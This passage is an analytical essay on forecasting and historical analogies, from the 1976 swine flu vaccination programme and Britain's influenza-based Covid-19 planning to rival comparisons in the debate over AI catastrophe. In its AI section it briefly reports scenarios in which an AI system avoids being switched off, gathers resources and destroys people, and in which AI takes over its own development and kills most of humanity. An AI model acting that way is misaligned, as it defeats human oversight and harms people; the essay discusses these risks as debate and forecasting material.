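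*Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that 13 soldiers were hospitalized or died with the virus, and estimates from blood tests that it infected up to about 230. The last of the 13 entered hospital on February 9, so the outbreak was probably almost over before anyone knew what had caused it. Nobody ever isolated the virus outside the base. But officials could not know this in February, and a few quiet weeks did not prove that the virus had gone.

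US health officials in 1976 had better reasons to think of 1918 than Bush had to think of Munich in Prague. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study commissioned by President Carter's health secretary, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) explain that scientists blamed a closely related virus for the 1918 pandemic. The new virus had clearly passed from person to person, and nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies against it.

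None of this showed how deadly the Fort Dix virus would be. No laboratory test could measure that, and the same kind of virus had caused only mild illness in the 1920s. Someone who compared it with its relatives from 1918 would have expected a catastrophe, rather than the mild illness suggested by those from 1925.

The timing of the virus also seemed to fit a pattern. On February 13, the leading influenza researcher Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the New York Times that pandemics had come every eleven years, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and that another was coming. Walter Dowdle, who in 1976 ran the laboratory at the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) that identified the virus, concludes in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) that there is no such cycle. The epidemic of the 1940s came from a modified version of an existing strain, so it should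 not have counted as a pandemic. Without it, the pandemics were in 1890, 1918, 1957 and 1968, with gaps of 28, 39 and 11 years.

### How "possible" became "will"

On March 10 the committee that advised the CDC on vaccination met to discuss Fort Dix. Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. Most members told Neustadt and Fineberg afterwards that they had put the chance between 2 and 20 percent, but at the meeting they did not discuss these figures and agreed only that a pandemic was possible. Over the next two weeks the warning passed from the CDC's director, David Sencer, to the health secretary, David Mathews, and then to President Gerald Ford.

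| March 1976 | Chance that the virus would spread | How bad it would be |
|---|---|---|
| 10th: committee members, privately | Mostly 2 to 20 percent | Nobody expected an exact repeat of 1918 |
| 13th: Sencer's memo | "Strong possibility" | Related to the virus that killed 450,000 Americans |
| 15th: Mathews's note to the budget director | There "will be a major flu epidemic" | One million American deaths |
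| 24th: Ford's announcement | "Very real possibility" | Nobody knew exactly |

In five days, odds of at least 4 to 1 against had become a prediction, partly because the experts would not give officials a number. In *Reflections*, the chapter of the book that draws lessons from the affair, Neustadt and Fineberg write that Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of refusing, because they thought it unprofessional to quantify a judgment without laboratory evidence. When Mathews asked what the probability was, an official told him it was unknown. Mathews took this to mean more than zero and decided that the government would have to act.

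Officials also combined two separate questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. If the chance of each was 2 percent, the chance of another 1918 would be 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. If each was 20 percent, it would be 1 in 25, still far too low to say that it "will" happen.

They had family stories instead of a number. When Mathews's staff heard about the virus, their meeting turned into an exchange of stories about 1918. Cooper's father, a physician, had told him ghastly ones, and Mathews gave Ford a new book about the pandemic. Sencer and Millar (2006) say in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that the CDC had deliberately played down 1918 and that a member of Mathews's staff brought it up. But Sencer's memo lists the deaths of 1918 among its opening facts, so Neustadt and Fineberg seem right to trace the comparison to him.

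### A decision that could have waited

An honest estimate of the odds might not have changed the decision. Mathews said later that no politician could tell voters after a disaster that a chance of 2 or 5 percent had seemed too small to act on. His view can also be defended on medical grounds. If a repeat of the 1918 pandemic would have killed a million Americans, a 1 in 2,500 chance of one amounts to 400 deaths on average. Neustadt and Fineberg put the vaccine's risk of death at about 1 in 2 million, or about 107 deaths if all 213 million Americans received it. A highly effective vaccine would therefore have been worth giving even at those odds, although nobody knew its risk in March 1976.

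The stronger criticism is that the government could have ordered the vaccine in March and stored the doses until there was a second outbreak, leaving the decision to vaccinate for later. The order itself could not wait, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and would soon slaughter the roosters. Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee, asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, and nobody answered him.

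Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling because the vaccine took two weeks to work and they thought air travel would spread the virus faster than clinics could respond. Their objection had some merit, since even the state officials most sceptical of the programme thought they would have needed up to two months to plan and vaccinate. Sencer and Millar add that the widespread outbreaks of 1918 came several months after an early one at an army base, so a quiet spring was little reassurance. Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination decades later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

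Other people who remembered 1918 preferred to wait. Dowdle describes an editorial in the British journal Nature that urged caution about stockpiling and vaccination until the situation was clearer. In an exercise in April and May, 15 American experts finally gave numerical estimates. They put the chance of further swine flu outbreaks at 10 percent, and thought an epidemic would be more like those of 1957 and 1968 than that of 1918. Schoenbaum and McNeil, who helped to run the exercise, calculated that at 10 percent the government would get more benefit for its money by vaccinating only part of the population. A programme for adults aged 25 and over would be economically justified if more than 59 percent of them accepted the vaccine.

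By then Ford had committed himself. On March 24 he asked a group of scientists whether to go ahead, and all of them raised their hands. The group included the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, but not Alexander. Ford offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone with private doubts. Nobody came, though one of the experts later regretted staying silent. Ford then asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

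### Forty million vaccinations

A dispute over who would compensate people harmed by the swine flu vaccine delayed the programme until October 1. By December 16, more than 40 million Americans had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier influenza season. During that time, doctors found one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

They did find people with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and sometimes death. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) reports 1,098 patients who fell ill between October and January, of whom 532 had recently been vaccinated. It estimates just under one extra case for every 100,000 vaccinations, or a little under 400 among 40 million people. NEJM Clinician summarises estimates that the risk was four to eight times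 normal in the six weeks after vaccination. That risk would have been small compared with the danger of a pandemic, but no pandemic had come, and it was enough to stop the programme.

Sencer and Millar think the government was right to start the 1976 swine flu vaccination program, because it is better to overreact when lives are at stake. One outcome can't settle this, since a danger with a 10 percent chance of happening doesn't happen nine times out of ten. A forecaster who said 10 percent would have a Brier score of 0.01, where lower is better, and one who treated Mathews's "will" as 95 percent would score about 0.90. The government acted on a much worse forecast than the experts' private ones, which were quite good.

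However, false alarms do harm beyond the vaccine's side effects. The new administration replaced Sencer, and *Reflections* argues that the CDC's loss of credibility could lead to deaths if the agency correctly foresaw the next disaster. The vague forecast also made the programme hard to stop. As long as Cooper told Ford that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown, months without a case gave Ford no reason to reconsider.

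### Planning for influenza and getting a coronavirus

According to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, American officials before 1976 mostly planned for a pandemic only after someone had detected a new influenza virus. Governments later kept standing plans. Britain's last plan before Covid-19 dated from 2011 and was also for influenza, and The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* notes that two successive health secretaries failed to update it.

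The retired judge Heather Hallett chairs the public inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19. In *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, Hallett (2024) concludes that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and that the government virtually abandoned its only pandemic strategy when it first faced a real one. The National (2024) reports that she also found that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable.

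Officials had been right about the scale of the danger. In 2017 the government's public register of risks said that an influenza pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in Britain, and Covid-19 killed about 230,000. That forecast was far more accurate than the air-raid forecast of the 1930s. But the same register said that an outbreak of some other new disease might kill up to 100 people.

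Using influenza as the model for planning affected what the government was ready to do. The 2011 strategy treated stopping a new influenza virus as impossible and any attempt as a waste of resources. This is reasonable for influenza, because a person who catches it typically infects others within about three days, which leaves little time to find their contacts. With Covid-19, this interval was initially closer to five or six days, so contact tracing had a better chance of working.

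A government that doesn't expect to contain a disease has little reason to build a large testing system. Hallett found that Britain had given too little attention to a system it could expand to test people, trace their contacts and isolate them. On March 12, 2020, with cases rising quickly, Britain stopped testing most people outside hospitals and asked those with a new cough or a fever to stay at home. That advice would prevent much of the spread of a disease that people mainly pass on while they feel ill, but people with Covid-19 often infected others before they had symptoms, or without ever having any.

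The pandemic that began in 1889, one of the planners' precedents, may have been caused by a coronavirus. Dowdle counts it as influenza, but the table of past pandemics in Hallett lists its cause as uncertain, either influenza or a coronavirus that now causes colds. The table also lists infection without symptoms as probably widespread. If the cause was a coronavirus, planners who looked back at the "Russian flu" had a precedent for Covid-19 but mistook it for influenza.

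Planning for the wrong disease was only part of the problem. Hallett considers Britain ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, with hospitals already near capacity, responsibility spread across a confusing array of bodies, and advisers prone to groupthink. A severe influenza pandemic might have gone badly too. The Inquiry's second report, in November 2025, cited modelling estimates that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. That figure measures the effect of the delay, for which the influenza plan was one of several reasons.

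### SARS as the source case

Officials in parts of East Asia had a more recent epidemic in mind. SARS, also a coronavirus disease, infected about 8,000 people in 2003 and killed nearly 800. Health workers ended it by finding and isolating the sick. On December 31, 2019, the day China's outbreak became widely known, Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan. After MERS, a related disease, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency.

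Adding a few more places to the comparison weakens the case that places which remembered SARS did well and places which remembered influenza did badly.

| | Probable SARS cases in 2003 | Reported Covid-19 deaths per million by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 346 | Less than 1 |
| Hong Kong | 1,755 | About 20 |
| Canada | 251 | About 410 |
| Australia | 6 | About 35 |
| New Zealand | 1 | About 5 |
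| United Kingdom | 4 | About 1,100 |

Canada had one of the worst SARS outbreaks outside Asia, yet its Covid-19 death rate in 2020 was at least ten times Australia's. New Zealand had an influenza plan, much as Britain did, but dropped it in March 2020 and set out to eliminate the virus. Its success suggests that starting with the wrong source case matters less if a government abandons it quickly. The places also differed in how early the virus arrived, how easily they could close their borders and how readily people wore masks, so six rows aren't enough to isolate the effect of remembering SARS.

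The date of the comparison also matters. Hong Kong had become very good at keeping Covid-19 out but was badly prepared for an outbreak. In early 2022, the disease killed about 9,000 people there within a few months, many of them older and unvaccinated. That is more than 1,200 deaths per million, slightly above Britain's figure for 2020.

SARS was also a misleading guide to how Covid-19 spread. SARS patients were most infectious once they were seriously ill, so officials could contain it by looking for sick people. Anyone who relied on that comparison would have underestimated spread by people without symptoms, perhaps by more than someone thinking of influenza. British officials also knew about SARS, and their forecast of up to 100 deaths from a new disease probably reflects how few people SARS and MERS had harmed in Britain. They seem to have learned that such outbreaks stay small, whereas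 Taiwan's officials had learned from SARS that containment takes enormous effort.

### "Just the flu"

In early 2020, many people made the opposite mistake from Mathews by comparing COVID-19 with seasonal influenza. On March 9, President Donald Trump wrote on Twitter that the common flu had killed 37,000 Americans the previous year and that nothing had shut down, whereas the coronavirus had so far killed 22.

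Both numbers were about right, but one was the total for a finished season and the other came from the first weeks of an epidemic that was growing fast. If deaths double every three days, 22 becomes 37,000 in about 32 days. The reported American toll passed 37,000 in mid-April, less than six weeks after Trump's message, and reached about 350,000 by the end of the year. Seasonal flu also meets a population with some immunity and a vaccine, and in early 2020 people had neither against Covid-19. (Those weeks have since become a source case themselves, in arguments about AI.)

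People have compared new diseases to both seasonal influenza and the 1918 pandemic, so saying that a disease is like the flu conveys very little unless the speaker specifies which one.

### What the influenza plans were worth

Planners had to prepare for something, and in 2011 influenza was a reasonable forecast for the next fast-moving respiratory pandemic. Every earlier one whose cause scientists were sure of had been influenza, including one just two years before. It was much less reasonable to have no strategy for anything else.

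Britain also used parts of its influenza plans in 2020. A draft law for an influenza pandemic became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within days. Hospitals drew on masks and gloves stockpiled for influenza, but the stockpile contained no gowns. The stockpiled influenza drugs were useless against Covid-19. The American programme of 1976 also left behind a better monitoring system than any before it, which had detected the cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

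An invented example shows when a specialised preparation is worth buying. Suppose that a stock of influenza drugs would save 50,000 lives in an influenza pandemic and none in any other. For the same price, extra hospital capacity would save 40,000 lives in either. If p is the chance that the next pandemic is influenza, the drugs save more lives on average only when

50,000p > 40,000,

which means that p has to be above 80 percent. Someone very sure of the shape of the next disaster should buy the drugs. Someone who thinks influenza is merely the most likely cause should buy the beds.

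### Preparing for more than one disease

Buying the beds is a simple case of planning for capabilities, which means building things that would help in many different epidemics. Other examples are laboratories that can switch to a new test, protective equipment, and vaccine methods that researchers can adapt to a new virus.

Vaccines provide the best evidence that this can work. Researchers had spent years developing messenger RNA vaccines, which carry instructions for making a piece of a virus. These vaccines do not have to be grown in eggs, whereas in 1976 officials had to worry about having enough roosters to fertilise the eggs used to make influenza vaccine. Researchers had also learned from MERS how to stabilise the piece they needed from a coronavirus. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first volunteer received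 a vaccine on March 16.

There is less evidence from later years. Hallett recommended fundamental reform, including a new strategy that the government would test in a national exercise at least every three years, and the governments of the United Kingdom had responded by January 2025, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*. In autumn 2025 Britain held a large national exercise about a fictional enterovirus, which was related to polio rather than to influenza or the coronaviruses. An exercise can reveal confusion about who is in charge, but it can't show how many lives a plan would save. In August 2025 the American government cancelled about $500 million of work on messenger RNA vaccines, even though the technology had already proved itself.

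Planners who build general capabilities still have to forecast. To choose between a laboratory network that can process 2,000 tests a day and one that can process 2 million, they have to imagine an epidemic of some size and speed. They may also find it harder to get money for an unnamed disease than for another 1918, given how little weight people put on "something else". Somebody also has to decide when to use what they have built. Alexander's 1976 question about what evidence would make the government change course needs an answer before the next outbreak, whichever virus causes it.

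## Rival comparisons in the debate about AI catastrophe

Epidemic planners can draw on earlier epidemics, but there is no earlier case of humans building something more capable than themselves. People who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence therefore rely on comparisons with other kinds of cases, as do people who think the fear is foolish.

People in this debate also fear different things. In the classic scenario, described in an UnHerd essay, an AI system pursues a goal as people wrote it, not as they meant it. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system has more resources and nobody can switch it off, so a system much cleverer than people might destroy them to secure both. Other people worry more about humans misusing AI, or about losing their jobs to it. A comparison that suits one of these dangers may be useless for the others.

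### The atomic bomb

The UnHerd essay uses the atomic bomb to argue about what laypeople should believe when experts disagree. As early as 1909, the radiochemist Frederick Soddy argued that splitting atoms could release enough energy to power cities or blow them up. Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, said in 1933 that anyone who expected power from atoms was talking "moonshine". The next day the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes both reactors and bombs possible.

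The essay compares Soddy to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who warn that it could kill everyone. It compares Rutherford to a third pioneer, Yann LeCun, who calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous". It concludes that a layperson in 1933 couldn't have known which physicist was right and should have been unsure, and that it is frightening to be unsure whether someone is about to invent a weapon that destroys cities. According to the essay, the most likely outcome is still that humanity survives AI and mostly benefits from it.

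This is a good argument against putting the chance of catastrophe at zero, but it doesn't help a forecaster much beyond that. People remember Soddy and Rutherford because Soddy, who raised the alarm, was right. In the swine flu affair of 1976, Edwin Kilbourne raised the alarm, and his more doubtful colleagues had the better forecast. Soddy was also right about the energy long before anyone knew how to release it, so novelists were left to imagine what form the danger would take. H. G. Wells, inspired by Soddy's work, described atomic bombs that went on exploding for days.

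By August 2, 1939, a month before Germany invaded Poland, Szilard could be much more specific. That day Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped write. It said that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that one such bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. It also noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. A reader could check most of these claims, unlike a remark that the present feels like 1938.

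The letter was still wrong in places. It suggested the bombs might be too heavy for aircraft, and Germany never came close to building one. The United States built one through the Manhattan Project, which the letter's warning helped to start.

Something similar may have happened with AI. The historian Niall Ferguson (2023), in *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, recounts that Sam Altman and the other founders of OpenAI set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they thought AI could be dangerous. Computing power cost more than a nonprofit could raise, so Altman added a for-profit company and sold a large stake to Microsoft. OpenAI was now in the kind of race it had hoped to avoid. Dario Amodei, who had worked on safety there, left and founded a competitor, Anthropic.

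Governments instead treat the Manhattan Project as a reason to hurry. The historian Adam Tooze observed in a Financial Times column, which Caixin published in Chinese, that Donald Trump's White House has linked its Genesis Mission for AI directly to the project. On this reading, the catastrophe to fear is China developing the technology first. People who want limits on AI cite the later treaties, but Ferguson doubts that they are encouraging. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear research under international control, and kept developing biological weapons after a treaty banned them in 1975. Ferguson thinks a complete freeze on AI research has about as much chance as the Baruch Plan had.

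People therefore use the same nuclear history to argue for building faster, for negotiating, and for giving up on negotiation. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, and there are at least two reasons to agree. First, a government ran the Manhattan Project and could have ended it with an order, whereas much of AI development is in private hands. Ferguson cites a count in which private companies produced 32 significant machine-learning models in 2022 and universities produced three. Second, a bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it, while the people most worried about AI fear a system that acts on its own.

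Ferguson calls nuclear and biological weapons the "obvious analogy" but prefers to compare AI to an invasion by aliens that humans have built themselves. He expects the harm to come from programs that imitate people so well that they drive us into civil war. This harm is so different from a nuclear explosion that someone who prepared for one would be poorly prepared for the other.

### February 2020

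Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, published the essay "Something Big Is Happening" in February 2026. Pavón writes in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that people have read it more than 70 million times. In Fortune's shorter version, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), Shumer asks readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. About three weeks later the whole world had changed. Shumer thinks we are now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

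In this comparison, AI stands for the virus and programmers for the few who noticed it early. Shumer's evidence comes mostly from his own job. He says he describes an app he wants, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to finished work. He expects an economic disaster, citing Amodei's prediction that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Extinction is not part of his argument in the Fortune version.

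The comparison is strongest in showing how people can misjudge exponential growth. Suppose AI can do 1 percent of office tasks, and the share doubles every six months. After a year and a half the share is only 8 percent, and most people will have noticed little. After another year and a half it is 64 percent.

But many growth curves that start this way stop early. The Fort Dix virus disappeared after a single outbreak. People remember February 2020 because the growth continued. An epidemic slows when the virus runs out of people to infect or people change their behaviour, whereas progress in AI would slow if developers ran short of chips, electricity, money or ideas. The history of Covid-19 doesn't help us judge when that might happen.

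Pavón objects that the virus was biological and spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and liability rules. Chilson and Frazier (2026) replied in Fortune nine days after Shumer's essay appeared. They accept that AI completes long and complex tasks at record speed, but call the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

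Events since February partly support both sides. Capabilities have kept rising fast. But in October, Todd (2026) noted in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that large effects on employment and economic output had not appeared, as most forecasters had expected. This is consistent with Shumer's view that the ability would come first and take some time to spread through the economy. But it makes the three weeks of 2020 a poor guide to timing, even for what Shumer predicts.

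### Whether familiar analogies console people

Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that when people reach for history in an extreme moment, they usually pick a story that ends well, such as the defeat of fascism, the superpowers' management of the nuclear arms race, or the West's victory in the Cold War. Someone who says that we live in an interregnum implies that a new order will follow, and someone who says that China faces a middle-income trap implies that its growth will end and the old hierarchy will return. This objection would apply to most of the comparisons people make, whatever they want to prove.

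In each case, Tooze says, people start from uncertainty, turn to history and arrive at a story with a reassuring conclusion. Nobody states the conclusion, which he thinks makes it more consoling. He asks whether people would cite these stories so lightly if they really ended in nightmares. People also cite history selectively, talking more about a new fascism than about the Holocaust, and more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima.

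He concedes that a consoling story can rally allies to a battle they might win, but he worries that people who tell such stories underestimate the danger and, above all, how new their situation is. With AI, he thinks the novelty is largely financial. He quotes Esteban Actis's observation that if the government had stopped the Manhattan Project in 1942, it would not have noticeably affected the American economy, whereas stopping the AI boom in 2026 would bring the economy down. If so, people who liken AI to Los Alamos will underestimate how hard AI is to stop.

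Tooze himself suggests imagining the film *Dr. Strangelove* crossed with films about Wall Street greed. This still relies on familiar stories, which shows how hard it is to describe something new without comparing it to anything.

The comparison with 1938–39 is a good test of Tooze's argument, because those years led to both a catastrophe and a victory. When Truman or George H. W. Bush cited the 1930s, the victory was part of the appeal, since it implied that firm leaders could put things right, and sooner this time. Tooze's objection seems correct for such speeches, but it doesn't fit Donald Tusk's use of a photograph of the beach at Sopot, taken the day before the war began. Poland lost nearly six million citizens and then spent four decades under communist rule, so a Polish listener has little reason to find 1939 reassuring.

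Tooze gives no evidence about which ending listeners have in mind, and it may depend on the listener as much as on the analogy. A listener might even take 1939 to mean both that war is almost certain and that our side will win it, and so be too alarmed and too comfortable at the same time.

His objection is hardest to answer when the feared event is human extinction. Every past case that people can cite had survivors who rebuilt and wrote histories, so historical comparisons will always make extinction look more like something people recover from. Even Shumer, in an alarming essay, consoles readers by promising that those who start using AI seriously now will come out best.

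### The long list of false alarms

Sceptics also draw on history, comparing warnings of AI catastrophe to earlier prophecies of doom. The political scientist John Mueller (2026) lists some of these in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. After the First World War, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilization. After the second, the diplomat Joseph Grew called war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward a nuclear war. The Cold War ended peacefully, and Mueller thinks the alarmists moved on to Japan, China, terrorism and finally AI.

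*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay by James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists earlier predictions of catastrophe. The New Republic announced an age of famine in 1964, and in the early 1970s writers thought the earth could not sustain four billion people, though it now has eight billion. Lewis calls the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence nonsense, and fears that this idea will lead to regulation that makes people poorer. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) likewise puts AI at the end of a series that includes pollution, overpopulation and global warming.

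These writers compare today's warnings with earlier ones and say little about AI itself. The comparison implies that catastrophe is very unlikely, so it doesn't describe how one would unfold.

Some of the alarms were less false than the lists suggest. The prime minister was wrong that European civilization would end, but a listener who dismissed him would have been unprepared for the worst war in history. Lewis mocks a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, because Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years. But that figure counts only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that there were nearly 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was closer than most people were in 2019.

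Other alarms may have helped prevent what they predicted. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) describes a wave of fear in the 1920s about new weapons and thinking machines. In 1924 Winston Churchill wrote that only the first chapter of a terrible book about poison gas had been written. The following year governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and armies did not use gas on European battlefields in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation may have mattered more than the treaty, but that fear was also a response to the danger. Mueller agrees with a newspaper editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. People seldom make that decision unless someone has been alarmed about the innovation.

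The lists also include only alarms that proved false, which makes them as misleading as a list of only the crises that led to war. A fair count would include alarms that came true, chosen by the same rule. Malo Bourgon, who heads an AI safety organisation, made this point to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca. He agreed that many people who warned about past technologies were wrong, but said that nuclear weapons turned out to be real. Lewis accepts that nuclear weapons are an exception, the only technology ever to threaten humanity's existence. In 1933, however, a writer with a similar list could have said that no technology had ever done so.

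Lists of failed prophecies have a further problem when the prophecy is human extinction, because nobody would be alive to read a list that included a correct one. The list would look the same to its readers whether humanity had been safe all along or very lucky. Our survival may still be some evidence of safety, because survival is more likely in a safe world, but it is weaker evidence than a long list of failures makes it seem. This objection doesn't excuse the failed predictions of Morgenthau and Grew, since a third world war would probably have left survivors to see that they had been right.

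Mueller's list is evidence against confident predictions of catastrophe. Suppose ten people each give a 90 percent chance to a different, independent catastrophe. If 90 percent is the right figure, the chance that none of the ten happens is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the right figure is 10 percent, that chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Mueller's examples are not independent, since several concern the same feared war, but the predictions were certainly not well calibrated. His history is therefore a good reason to distrust Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher whom Ferguson quotes as saying that "literally everyone on Earth will die" if somebody builds a superhuman AI under present conditions. It is a much weaker reason to distrust someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent.

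Mueller calls today's alarmists more "cagey" than Morgenthau, because if humanity is still here in ten years, they can claim to have been 90 percent right. He is right that such forecasts are hard to refute. If each warning gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, 44 independent warnings would have to fail before the chance of such a run fell below 1 percent, which is too many to wait for. But a forecaster who believes the risk is 10 percent shouldn't say 90 percent just to make the forecast easier to test. It is better to ask forecasters to predict what will happen in the meantime.

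### Judging the forecasters by their record

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman (2026) compares the people making the forecasts instead of drawing on distant precedents. He writes that one group says reasonable things and keeps being wrong, while the other says things that sound insane and keeps being right. He admits that he used to agree with the first group.

His main example of a sceptic is the commentator Ed Zitron, who wrote in 2024 that generative AI had peaked. An engineer, Dan Luu, went through 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one wrong. On the other side, Bregman chooses Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 described a 2026 in which AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own, and hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly. Both things happened. Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario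 in which AI takes over its own development and, in 2030, kills most of humanity with biological weapons. (The scenario also has a second ending, in which the leading company slows down and humanity survives.)

The past case here is a person's earlier forecasts, and the inference is that someone who has been right will be right again. This is better than most analogies because the forecasts are recent, concern the same technology and often have dates. But Bregman chose his two examples after seeing the results. Many people wrote about AI in 2021, so some were bound to do well and others to do as badly as Zitron.

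AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks prominent predictions, gives a different impression. By August it had settled five forecasts and marked only one as correct, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses include Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five forecasts are far too few to judge a field by, and the website selects the most attention-grabbing ones. But Hinton's miss fits poorly with a simple division between alarmed people who are right and calm people who are wrong.

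Bregman also reports that the world is now five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, raised that estimate to about 75 percent in July. At that pace, the world in November 2026 would have been about five months behind the scenario.

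The two claims may concern different things. Bregman bases his on new evidence about how fast AI is speeding up AI research. METR, which tests AI systems, investigated Anthropic and found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with roughly 80 percent of the speedup coming from AI itself. The authors' percentage averages many measures, so progress could be ahead on the measure that matters most for the story and behind on the others, but a reader who sees only "five months ahead" wouldn't know that.

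### What forecasters said in 2022, and how they have done

A tournament is a fairer way to compare groups, because the organisers record everyone's forecasts before anyone knows the results. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. About half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, and the rest were mostly specialists in particular dangers. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. These were the median estimates of the chance by 2100:

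| | Superforecasters | Specialists in that danger |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |

The groups differed by a factor of two on nuclear catastrophe and nearly six on AI catastrophe. This would fit the idea that disagreement grows when there are fewer precedents, though it may also reflect who chooses to study AI risk. Participants worked in teams, read one another's reasons and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. The estimates are now dated, since the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

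Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but the participants also answered questions about nearer dates. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 percent. It happened in July 2025, so their Brier scores on that question were about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The institute later found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Across resolved questions on all subjects, however, the groups were about equally accurate, and people who saw more long-run danger were not clearly better or worse at the short-run questions.

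Todd's review covers the 18 months to October 2026 and uses a newer panel of forecasters, his own predictions, and a survey of AI researchers.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
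| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

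On both tests in the table, Todd had been more optimistic about progress than most of the panel. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, while experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to expect too much too soon, and someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and several are his own, but the errors are so consistently in one direction that a different choice would probably not reverse the result.

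The errors came partly from treating a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test as a small step. Todd now thinks it is as large as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, because both are doublings. People made much the same mistake in February 2020, so Shumer's comparison holds up well on this point.

### Why being right about AI is not enough

A forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe has at least two parts:

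chance of catastrophe = chance that AI becomes capable enough × chance of catastrophe if it does

Tests of mathematics and programming bear almost entirely on whether AI will become capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that Anna gives a 90 percent chance that it does so by 2030, and a 2 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. Ben gives 20 percent and 50 percent. Overall, Anna's probability of catastrophe is 1.8 percent and Ben's is 10 percent. If AI does become that capable by 2030, Anna will have the better Brier score, 0.01 against Ben's 0.64. Anyone who trusts the better forecaster will then adopt her 2 percent, even though the score measures only her forecast of capability.

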